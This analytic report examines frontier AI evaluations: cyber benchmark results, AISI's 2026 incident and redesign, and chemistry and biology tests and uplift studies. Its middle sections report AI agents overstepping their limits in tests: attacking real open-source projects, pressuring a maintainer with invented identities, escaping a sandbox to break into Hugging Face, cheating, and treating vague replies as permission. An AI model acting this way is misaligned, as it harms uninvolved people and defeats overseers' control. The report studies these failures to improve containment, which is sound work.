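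Even the drop from short tasks to scenarios depends on how one counts. Astra solved 20 of the 22 short tasks (91%) and nine of the ten scenarios (90%) at least once, which is almost no drop. But it was less reliable on the scenarios, which are longer attacks, and averaged a success rate of about 66% on the nine it could solve.

The comparison between the two models is more informative, because both faced the same tasks under the same rules. On network attacks, Sol scored 94% and Astra 100%, so an evaluator who saw only those results would have thought them nearly equal. But Astra solved two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges as Sol. On AISI's Zero Energy, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. The short tasks had become too easy to show how much the models differed on harder targets.

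Long scenarios with known routes gave a much better idea of progress on real systems. From Sol to Astra, the odds of success rose by a factor of 3.9 on CyScenarioBench and 3.5 on FrontierCyber. This comparison covers only one pair of models, so it can't establish a rule.

Astra's later successes make Sol's FrontierCyber results easier to interpret. Astra found a usable route in 86 challenges, so at least that many were solvable. Sol solved 34, which is at most 40% of the challenges now known to be solvable, so impossible challenges don't fully explain its low score. There is no similar check on Astra yet, and its failures on the other 140 could mean that it missed a route or that there was none.

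Irregular's difficulty predictions do not fit the results very well. Sol's success rate was almost the same on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and both models did better on Hard than on Medium. One reason may be that features that make a system difficult for people, such as code that is tedious to read, hardly slow a model down. Irregular warns that any single prediction can be wrong, but that doesn't fully explain the mismatch, since such errors should mostly average out across a difficulty band.

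Elite was the only band with no solved challenges, but it must be small. If the percentages count solved challenges in the same way as the totals, the other three bands contain at least about 195 of the 226 challenges, leaving at most about 30 for Elite. A model with a 10% chance of solving each of 30 challenges would solve none of them about 4% of the time. With 15 challenges, that rises to 21%. The result therefore makes frequent success on the hardest systems unlikely but can't rule out occasional success.

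Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI, however, placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines that level as the ability either to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

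The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. In OpenAI's own tests, experts found that Astra without safeguards could attack hardened browsers and operating systems through unknown flaws. Zero Energy resembles the second criterion, since the models received only an objective and worked out their own route through a hardened network. But "hardened" has no agreed meaning. A network with strong settings and two-month-old updates is hardened compared with most companies' networks, but may still be much easier to attack than the systems in Irregular's Elite band.

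The flaws Astra found in real systems also differ in how much an attacker could do with them. One, in a widely used database system, could let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another was in a common browser, but Irregular had turned off a protective layer for the test, so an attacker would need another flaw to get through that layer. Astra also found a way for a phone app with read-only access to text messages to change or delete them. A completed FrontierCyber challenge can therefore be anything from most of a serious attack to one part of it.

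Evasion was the only skill in which Irregular found no progress. Sol scored 51% and Astra 52%, compared with 54% for GPT-5.5 on Irregular's evasion challenges in the spring. Both short tasks that Astra never solved must be evasion tasks, because it scored 100% in the other two categories. The numbers are small, but Zero Energy also hardly tested evasion, since it had no security team. Together, AISI's strongest result and Irregular's weakest suggest that an alert defender would hinder the Astra models more than a well-configured network would.

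### Old flaws and new ones

Even on a test without planted weaknesses, a model may get help from what it read in training. OpenAI tried to measure this with ExploitBench, the public set of known browser flaws that CAISI and AISI used for Kimi K3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores on the public set of 100% for Astra and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then built a private version from 20 serious flaws in the same browser engine, all from June to August 2026. On this version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%.

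Astra having seen the older flaws before does not explain the whole 61-point difference. OpenAI notes that some of the new flaws may not permit a full attack under the test's rules. If only half of them do, a score of 39% overall would be 78% of the maximum possible. The newer browser versions may also be harder to attack.

Sol's 5.5% is also misleading because the benchmark limits a model to 300 turns. OpenAI reports that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Nor is it fair to compare the 5.5% with Sol's 78.5% on the public set, which, as CAISI described it, gives points for intermediate milestones, while the new set counts only complete attacks.

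Even using the higher figure for Sol, Astra did more than three times as well on flaws that had only just become known. Memory of old flaws therefore can't explain most of the progress between the two models, though it may well have raised both models' scores on the public set. The 39% is the better guide to how a model would do against up-to-date software, but it is a rough estimate based on 20 flaws.

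OpenAI's new test also tells the model which flaw to use, which gives it a large head start over an attacker who has to discover one. During the test, however, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them as other starting points for its attacks.

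## When realistic tests reached real people: AISI's 2026 incident and redesign

Real attackers use the internet throughout an attack to download tools, read documentation and write to people who work for the target. Until July 2026, AISI gave models internet access on its cyber ranges too, partly so they could fetch tools and partly so their conditions would be close to a human attacker's. Late that month, some of the models used it to act against real people and organisations.

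### Ten runs out of 122

AISI was comparing a new range with an existing one, testing seven models in 122 runs. As usual, it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers from a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, then searched the transcripts. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across ten runs between 25 and 28 July.

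Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a newer model than Mythos Preview, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). The other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs (3%). The other five models had no such actions in their 44 combined runs.

A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one line of activity. Its run lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. AISI had asked it to retrieve protected data from the simulated network. Instead it attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software that the target relies on. The agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases human vigilance had stopped the agent and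 no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable one.

One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left behind. This is a problem for measurement as well as safety, because confidence intervals for a success rate normally assume that attempts are independent. If one attempt can leave help on the open internet for the next, the success rate no longer describes a model working alone. For the same reason, Mythos 5's nine runs may not be nine independent pieces of evidence about how the model behaves.

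AISI attributes the incident to several causes. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt made it look unsolvable within the intended scope. In other runs, the agent had all the instructions it needed and still went beyond the scope. The rules were also incomplete. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI had not previously thought this necessary for models with alignment training.

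AISI had already reported cheating in its cyber evaluations four days before the first of these actions. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI defines cheating as any out-of-scope or prohibited action a model takes to reach its goal. Such an action spoils the measurement even on a sealed network, and on a connected one it can also harm people. AISI says it had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

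### Did the model know?

At first, AISI could not say how far Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. It tested this in a follow-up study published on 23 October. Researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far and let it continue. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. In its reasoning, the model wrongly concluded that the targets were simulated. When researchers asked whether an attack would be harmful, it sometimes said it would and then attacked anyway.

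Anthropic ran a similar experiment. It replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The 83% is the chance of an attack once a run has reached that point, so it is consistent with the much lower share of Mythos 5's original runs that went wrong.

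These experiments suggest that clearer instructions alone may not have prevented the incident. A better prompt might have kept Mythos 5 from considering an attack on outsiders in some runs, but once it was considering one, telling it the facts made no measurable difference.

### The pause and the three changes

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. It had made three changes with support from the NCSC.

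The first change was tighter control of internet access. AISI's other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls, but the cyber ranges did not. Staff previously gave models internet access by default and must now justify it.

AISI also introduced real-time monitoring of runs, which can flag or block actions outside the task. In July, a general security alarm had caught the activity about three days after it began. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said in a statement on the incidents that detection after the fact "will not be enough" (NCSC).

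Finally, AISI changed how it designs the evaluations. Testers now assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and they limit in advance what it could reach. They also check that each task is correctly specified and that the intended route works. Checking the route suits a range like The Last Ones but not Zero Energy, which has no planted path. If a model finds no way through such a network, it may look outside it, so the test depends more heavily on containment, and AISI kept Zero Energy offline.

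### Other tests that reached outsiders

At OpenAI, models escaped from a cyber test that the company had meant to isolate. They used a previously unknown flaw in an internal service for fetching software packages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* reports that they were apparently looking for information that would help them solve the test or get around it. A hacking test calls for the same skills a model needs to attack its own container and gives it a motive to do so, and any service that links the container to the outside could let it out. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI later had agents attack its training environments, they found flaws in almost every service with limited internet access.

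Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cyber runs and found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real organisations from a test environment that Irregular provided. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that a configuration error had left the internet connection open, although the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access. The same fault affected Irregular's tests of OpenAI models, where a fictional target shared its name with a real website and GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the real one. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* also names Irregular as the tester in an incident involving Meta, and The Indian Express lists Google among the companies that have disclosed undesired behaviour by their agents. These incidents show that testers have to check isolation before a run and make sure that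 invented targets do not share names with real ones.

Such errors can also corrupt the results. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recounts one of Anthropic's cases, in which a model solved a capture-the-flag task by publishing a malicious package that real machines downloaded and ran. Someone who saw only the score would have thought the model had solved the task within its sealed setting. The commentary argues that customers should be able to find out later whether a fault affected their runs. To tell them, and to know which old scores to correct, the evaluator needs a record of each run's configuration.

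Both companies have since cut models off from the live internet. Anthropic requires outside testers to use hardened sandboxes (isolated software environments) with no internet access, monitor continuously, and confirm whether a task is possible. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October without live access and considers such access unnecessary for "most evaluation" too.

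### What an offline test leaves out

Disconnecting a test changes what it measures, and the errors do not all go the same way.

| Missing from an offline test | Likely effect on measured ability |
|---|---|
| Documentation, tools and reports of recent flaws | Too low |
| Published solutions to the test itself | More accurate, because an online score can be too high |
| Outside services, such as rented computers or other AI systems | Too low |
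| Real people whom the model could deceive | Too low |
| Real people and companies that notice, refuse or report | Too high |

Looking things up probably matters most for recent information. A flaw made public after a model was trained won't be in its training data, but an attacker with a browser can read about it in minutes. On a network two months behind on security updates, that information could decide whether an attack succeeds. Looking things up probably matters less for established techniques, which a strong model has already learned.

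Public tasks are an exception, because cutting models off from published solutions, as Peters did, makes the results more accurate. Even on a private task, a connected model may find something that an earlier run left behind, as happened at AISI.

Leaving people out of a test could bias the result either way. Deceiving an employee may be much easier than defeating a well-configured server, and an offline range without simulated staff doesn't measure that skill. But people also obstruct attackers. In July, the maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only inside an isolated environment. The agents' most serious attempts to exploit people failed, though one small set of runs can't show how often such attempts would fail elsewhere.

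These omissions matter more when a model fails than when it succeeds. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a success proves the model can do at least that much, though it is unclear how far the ability carries over to another setting. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy shows that they did not need the internet to take over that network. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure there is weaker evidence of its limits, since documentation and tools might have helped it. AISI would have to run Sol on the same range with those resources to measure how much they help.

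OpenAI's replacement for live access makes such an experiment safer. Its models can browse a large collection of stored web pages without touching a real site. Evaluators could use a similar collection to restore most of what a model would look up. They could also remove any solutions to the test, which is impossible on the live internet. But the pages would go out of date, and they can't replace a working online service or a person who answers a message.

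### Simulating the outside world

AISI has tried a more complete substitute that simulates even the outside world. On 28 September it reported that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release to see whether the model would attack targets outside its assignment. The environment included simulated open-source projects and developers, and the tests touched no live systems. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers.

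GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rates for Astra and Sol would fit 14 and three attacks in 48 runs each. With those counts, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol, so chance would be unlikely to explain the difference.

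The increase may have occurred because Astra is more likely than Sol to go outside its assignment, better at completing an attack once it starts one, or both. To separate these explanations, evaluators have to count attempts as well as completed attacks. AISI reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate than the two older models, which suggests that better skills don't fully explain the increase.

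The instructions were also less clear in some runs than in others. AISI later rewrote them to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Astra also often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A human supervisor could have said no, so the 29.2% is a poor estimate of how often Astra would do this under close supervision. It may be more relevant to agents that run for hours with nobody answering their questions.

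AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of these results. A model that notices it is in a simulation might attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, or behave better because it suspects a test. Concealing a simulation is difficult. In April, AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox and tried to conceal where it was, but the agent still identified AISI by name and inferred who one of its human operators was (AISI).

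Models also make the opposite mistake of treating real targets as simulated. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 correctly concluded that it was on the live internet, then reasoned its way back to believing that it was in a simulation. If a model makes this mistake, its behaviour in simulations may be a fair guide to its behaviour against real targets. AISI's October experiments support this for Mythos 5, which attacked just as often when the summary stated that the target was real, but they don't show the same for Astra.

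Of the two OpenAI models, Astra behaved worse than Sol in AISI's simulation but better in a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's test measures whether models go beyond their authorised targets when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI may have corrected the behaviour its own test measures without correcting related behaviour in other settings, or the two tests may prompt such behaviour in different ways. In either case, a good result on a test modelled on one past incident is weak evidence about how a model would behave in the circumstances of the next one.

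### Live access or containment

The main argument for live access is that it exposes such surprises, because the live internet contains things that the designers of a simulation overlooked. AISI did not anticipate the extent or severity of the deception it found in July, and information from earlier incidents helped it design later tests. It also acknowledges that finding kinds of failure not seen in earlier models remains an unsolved problem. An evaluator who never connects a model to the internet may miss behaviour that a real attacker or a careless user will be the first to encounter.

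But AISI's discovery put people at risk who had never agreed to take part. This objection grows stronger as models improve, because a more capable agent might succeed in an attack that a reviewer stopped in July. Biologists who test models face a similar conflict and use safe stand-ins for dangerous organisms. In cyber tests, stored pages can replace most live browsing, and simulated services and developers can replace some of what else a live connection provides, though these substitutes make the tests somewhat less realistic.

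Containment also has limits. OpenAI says it can't completely isolate its systems for now because some monitoring and testing processes need outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. OpenAI's agents escaped from some of the virtual machines meant to hold them, through flaws it has since fixed. Physically separating data centres from the internet would remove more ways out. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, points out that research teams would then have to work at data centres around the world, and he doubts the added security would be worth it (*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*).

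Diario TI describes a graded approach, drawing on a proposal by the writer Ava Callegari. Evaluators would start with simulated networks and copies of real services, then move to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. They would allow access to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations and human approval for certain actions. This seems a better default than either extreme, because evaluators can learn how a model treats simulated outsiders before the model can reach real ones.

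The authorised destinations could include companies that agree to be attacked, as many already do when they hire human security testers. Such a company could supply the real users, cloud services and attentive defenders that Zero Energy lacked. It would also need protection from an agent that ignores the agreed limits. Human testers can be held to a contract, but with Mythos 5 the limits would have to be built into the network.

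## AISI's chemistry and biology tasks

In cyber tests, evaluators can let a model attack a simulated target. Biology has no equivalent, because growing a pathogen for a test would create a real one, even in a sealed laboratory. AISI therefore tests models with questions, written plans and computer work, and it has published no time horizon for chemistry or biology.

Laboratory work is a poor fit for METR's method, which needs repeated attempts at each task. A language model can't do the physical work itself, so the result also depends on the skill of whoever does. An experiment can take weeks, partly because cells need time to grow, so its length is a poor measure of its difficulty. METR gives each model six attempts at each of 228 tasks, or 1,368 attempts in all. If each attempt were a two-week experiment, running them one after another would take more than 50 years.

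AISI mostly compares models' scores with those of human experts. It could instead calculate a horizon for its written tasks, but readers might easily mistake that for a measure of laboratory work. The table lists the main tasks in rough order of length. The times come from AISI and from *Long-Form Tasks*, a late-2024 description of AISI's methods by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink.

| Task | Time an expert needs | Expert baseline |
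|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions | Minutes | 48% in chemistry, 38% in biology |
| Troubleshooting questions in text | Minutes | 38% in chemistry, 44% in biology |
| Troubleshooting questions with images | – | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks |
| Long-form tasks (writing a protocol) | Several hours | – |
| Designing a plasmid on a computer | Weeks | – |

### Questions that most experts get wrong

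The chemistry and biology sets each contain over 280 questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain that AISI prefers open-ended questions because a model can solve multiple-choice questions by ruling out wrong answers. The question writers imagine a particular kind of user, sometimes including that user's likely misconceptions, and avoid questions that a simple web search would answer.

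Answers are usually 100–400 words long, too much for experts to mark by hand for every model. An AI grader compares each answer with expert-written guidance and marks it correct, partly correct or incorrect. Refusals get a separate mark, so AISI doesn't mistake them for a lack of knowledge. When AISI tests a much stronger model or one from a new family, experts usually grade 50 of its answers to check the AI grader.

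In 2022 the best models scored about 40% below the experts' baseline in biology. They passed it in early 2024 and, by the time of AISI's Trends Report in December 2025, scored up to 60% above it. These percentages are relative to the experts' score, so a 60% lead over a 38% baseline means a score of about 61%. The margin of error on 280 questions is roughly six percentage points either way, so a 23-point lead is too large to be due to chance.

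A weak expert baseline might explain some of the models' lead. AISI's experts had PhDs or comparable professional experience, such as four years in biosecurity policy, and someone from policy may know little about laboratory technique. Even PhD holders specialize, and a broad set of questions will often go beyond their field. How experts are paid also matters. When Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen paid people per answer, with a bonus for correct ones, some entered a short wrong answer to hard questions and moved on. If better-matched and better-motivated experts scored 50% in biology, the models' lead would shrink from 60% to 22%.

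AISI seems to have given experts reasonable conditions, at least in an earlier round with over 600 questions. According to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*, they could search the web and take up to an hour. The models' lead in written knowledge is probably real, though its size depends on who took the test. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the laboratory support that PhD researchers give.

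### Advice for an experiment that has gone wrong

The troubleshooting questions come closer to that kind of support. They cover what to do about common problems in an experiment. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model that AISI tested did so. The best scored around 83%, almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%, so the questions are close to saturation.

AISI wrote the image questions as if a novice following a protocol had sent a picture and asked about it. They include recognising colonies in a dish, dealing with contamination and reading instruments. Until shortly before the report, models gave far worse advice on these questions than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory would. Models first outperformed experts on them in mid-2025, about a year later than on the text questions.

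Both kinds of question leave out part of the difficulty, because whoever wrote the question has already noticed the problem and picked out the relevant facts or the right photograph. A novice in a real laboratory has to do that unaided, and may not realise that anything is wrong until the experiment fails days later. The format also puts the experts at a disadvantage, because there they could look at the sample and ask what happened the day before.

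AISI has some evidence that the advice helps in practice. In its internal studies, novices with access to a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But people who ask more questions may also be more careful or more motivated, so this doesn't show that the extra advice caused the success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a randomized trial, which avoids that problem. The trial had 153 participants and found no significant advantage from AI on its core tasks.

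### Protocols marked out of ten

A long-form task requires the model to write a complete protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Pencharz and colleagues expected a good solution to exceed 3,000 tokens, about ten times the length of an answer in an ordinary question set. The model has to make a series of linked choices, as an expert would, and put the steps in a workable order.

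An AI grader scores the protocol against a rubric that experts wrote for that task. The rubric is cumulative. A protocol must meet every requirement for the lower scores to earn a higher one, so the grader stops at the first level the protocol fails. The scale ran from 0 to 10 in the 2024 version and runs from 1 to 10 in the Trends Report. In both, a score below 5 means the protocol lacks an essential part and the experiment would fail as written.

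This strictness is appropriate for judging whether the whole protocol would work, but it hides differences between failures. Two protocols may both score 2 because they lack the same component, even if adding it would raise one to 3 and the other to 8. AISI therefore also gives partial credit for each requirement met, wherever it appears in the rubric. Partial credit is more useful for estimating what a model could do with an expert's help, since an expert might supply the one missing component in minutes.

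AISI first saw models write feasible protocols in late 2024. It later had a selection of protocols tested in a laboratory, and they proved feasible. That is much stronger evidence than a rubric score, but a selected group can't show how often a protocol with a passing score would work. Who carried out the protocols also matters, because experienced laboratory staff fill in gaps without noticing, and a novice with the same text might fail.

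### Finding the pieces and failing to join them

Plasmids are circular pieces of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. To design one on a computer, a model must identify the right sequences, retrieve them from databases, put them together and produce a correctly formatted file. AISI gives models web search and bioinformatics software. In the easy version of the retrieval test, the model receives the database keys for the sequences. In the hard version, it is told only the general goal and has to work out which sequences it needs and where to find them.

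By 2025 models could do even the hard version of retrieval, but they still struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish. They made errors such as joining the sequences in the wrong order. This is the clearest case in AISI's biology tests of a model completing parts of a task but failing at the whole. An evaluator who tested only retrieval would have seen scores rise steadily and could have concluded that plasmid design was nearly solved.

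The failure was in a step that retrieval tasks don't test. As with the possible bottleneck on The Last Ones, one weak step is enough to make the whole task fail, and a person's help with that step could be most of what a model needs to succeed. This is consistent with AISI's estimate that AI assistance might shorten the work from weeks to days, although models could not yet do it alone.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found a related pattern with its own test, ABC-Bench, which covers computer tasks involved in assembling viral DNA. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares models with PhD biologists who had at least two years of coding experience. The models matched or beat the biologists on well-documented procedures, but had mixed results on tasks that called for biological creativity. Because ABC-Bench tests each task separately, good results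 on all of them would not show that a model could carry the work from one task to the next.

### What 4.7 times the odds means

AISI has also run an uplift study in which non-experts wrote protocols for viral recovery (re-creating a virus in the laboratory). One group could use leading AI models and the other only the internet. The group with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

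In the press this became a claim about probability. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* says that AI models make success "almost five times more likely". Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if p₀ is the success rate with the internet alone and p₁ the rate with AI,

p₁ / (1 − p₁) = 4.7 × p₀ / (1 − p₀)

| Success with the internet alone | Success with AI | How many times more likely |
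|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

The press version is therefore about right only if almost nobody succeeded without AI. The difference between the first two rows matters a lot for judging the danger, because more than 95% of novices using the model still lack a workable plan in the first row, while most have one in the second.

AISI's study also measures only written protocols. A non-expert can copy much of what a model writes without understanding it, and if participants did this, the result mainly confirms that models write better protocols than novices do. Carrying out a protocol requires understanding it well enough to notice mistakes, a separate skill that the study did not test.

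### The price of testing safely

AISI uses harmless stand-ins in its biology tests, one of several precautions against spreading dangerous knowledge. In its published example of a long-form task, the model has to plan how to make petunias resistant to a pesticide without letting the modification spread to other plants. Another task is to produce large amounts of a bacterium that fights fungi. These tasks require planning and practical knowledge similar to what dangerous work requires, and models are less likely to refuse them. However, harmless procedures often have many published protocols, which may have been in a model's training data. A good score on the petunia task may therefore overstate how well the model would do with an organism that few people have written about.

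When a safer stand-in would be too unlike the real task, AISI uses riskier tasks and keeps them secret. Its charts label the image tasks only as anonymised tasks. Secrecy also keeps the questions out of training data, which makes high scores more credible. But outsiders can't judge whether the tasks are hard, the rubrics fair or the expert baseline reasonable. They have to trust AISI, whereas researchers who doubt the Lyptus horizon can recalculate it from the published data.

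The petunia task shows what such outsiders might find. Pencharz and colleagues report that the AI grader judged 86% of the protocols from o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024, to be feasible. Human experts checked a small sample of the passed protocols from various models and lowered the scores of more than 70%. A common reason was that the grader had accepted a generic component where the rubric required a specific one.

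The experts were applying the rubric literally, so the protocols they marked down might still have worked in a laboratory. Some of the lower scores may also have been passing ones. But if all the downgraded protocols had fallen below 5, and the sample were typical of o1-preview, its 86% would have been at most about 26%. An evaluator can fix such a rubric once someone notices the problem, but each task needs its own rubric, and Pencharz and colleagues found that little of the work carried over from one task to the next.

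AI graders can also err in the other direction, giving a low score to a valid method that the rubric's writers didn't think of. The writers were a small group, and their judgement also set the line between feasible and infeasible. AISI runs the grader ten times and takes the median, which reduces random errors but doesn't correct for gaps in the rubric.

The tasks probably lose the most realism by replacing the experiment with a rubric. Pencharz and colleagues point out that science always involves trial and error, and that a major obstacle is likely to be finding out why an experiment failed. A written protocol is a single attempt with no feedback. The researchers consider it unclear whether long-form tasks are good proxies for laboratory work. AISI tests troubleshooting in separate questions, and the results don't show whether the same person could follow a model's protocol and then use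 its advice to get the experiment to work.

### New results in 2026

AISI's tests cover models released up to October 2025. AISI lists only two chemistry and biology posts for 2026, both from 26 October and both about specialised biological AI tools. One examines whether coding agents can rebuild such tools from a published paper. The other finds that filtering the training data of openly available protein models works as a safeguard, but that further training may undo its effect. Neither updates the question, protocol or plasmid results.

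The change of subject may reflect a shift in the risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that AI agents combined with biological tools may have capabilities that don't show up when evaluators test each alone. If so, AISI's 2025 plasmid results would be a poor guide to what an agent with better tools could do a year later.

For newer general-purpose models, the most detailed public results come from developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts a well-resourced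 team would need to develop a new weapon.

The card sets marks for the automated tests, above which a result counts as notable.

| Test | Threshold | Anthropic's mark | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| DNA design | CB-1 | All 10 targets | 1 of 10 |
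| RNA modelling and design | CB-2 | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Exceeded |
| Predicting which virus shells assemble | CB-2 | Score of a specialised protein model | Exceeded |

Both CB-2 tests use proxy tasks. The virus in one is harmless and is used to deliver gene therapies. In the other, the RNA test, the model doesn't learn what the sequences do.

Mythos 5.1 exceeded the mark on five of the six tests. As a precaution, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, but does not claim to have proved that it has them. Anthropic does not treat the model as having CB-2 capabilities, even though it passed both marks, because the company considers passing those tests necessary but not sufficient. Its CB-2 decision therefore depends mainly on the judgement of people who worked with the model.

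Those people found the model strong at summarising literature and choosing between options, but rarely original. Its plans were overly optimistic, it was sometimes wrong by a factor of ten or more, and it missed how errors compound over a long programme. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of the errors, while others carried them forward. This seriously limits how well a high test score predicts what a novice could do with the model, and a test that grades the model's answers without a user can't measure the effect.

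### High scores and incomplete protocols

In Anthropic's earlier tests, Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on the long-form virology tasks, according to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the model's system card. But in a separate trial, none of the virology protocols that people wrote using the model was complete. They had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6. *CB Threat Models*, from the same source, describes the participants in Anthropic's uplift trials as PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise.

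The trial and the automated tasks differ in content and scoring, so part of the contrast may come from that. But an average of 4.3 failures is a long way from a working protocol. If failures occur independently, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution, the chance of having none is

P(no critical failure) = e^(−4.3) ≈ 1.4%

With Opus 4.6, about 0.1% of protocols would have had no critical failure. Cutting failures by a third therefore still leaves complete protocols rare. The average would have to fall to 0.7 critical failures per protocol for half of them to have none. A later model could do only moderately better on a count of mistakes and still be the first whose users regularly complete a protocol.

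The automated scores have also stopped tracking progress well. Mythos 5.1, a newer and generally stronger model than Mythos Preview, scored the same on the first virology task and lower on the second. On the questions with images, two older models changed places when Anthropic updated its test software, with Mythos 5 moving ahead of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA design test. It doubts that a passing design would work biologically, and says the grader may reject valid approaches and accept designs that would fail.

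Refusals also lower a model's score, whatever it knows, so Anthropic took several results from an earlier version without the usual safeguards. Even that version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. It may also have had weaker judgement than the final model, so the experts' complaints may somewhat overstate the final model's weaknesses.

One exercise gave results less favourable to the CB-2 verdict. Five teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Only two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialist teams' plans from the others, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the non-specialists largely overcame their lack of expertise. The exercise tested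 only planning, and with five teams it could easily have missed a real difference, but it suggests that a model can replace at least some specialist knowledge.

### Who checks the verdict

An outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2, but considers the evidence thin. It notes that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the decisive tests, and that only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third rated it zero, so replacing one person could have changed the overall result.

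The review also questions the budget in the RNA test. The humans had two to three hours, which the review values at $150 to $250 an hour, and the model had one million tokens, worth about $50. The humans' time therefore cost six to 15 times as much, though the review itself puts their resource advantage at two to ten times. Cyber evaluators have found that larger budgets can raise scores considerably, so Mythos 5.1 might do better on this test with more tokens.

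The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the same test results might have led to the opposite verdict. The new wording is defensible because a model can save experts time without giving anyone an ability they lacked. But saved time could greatly help a well-resourced team that already has some expertise.

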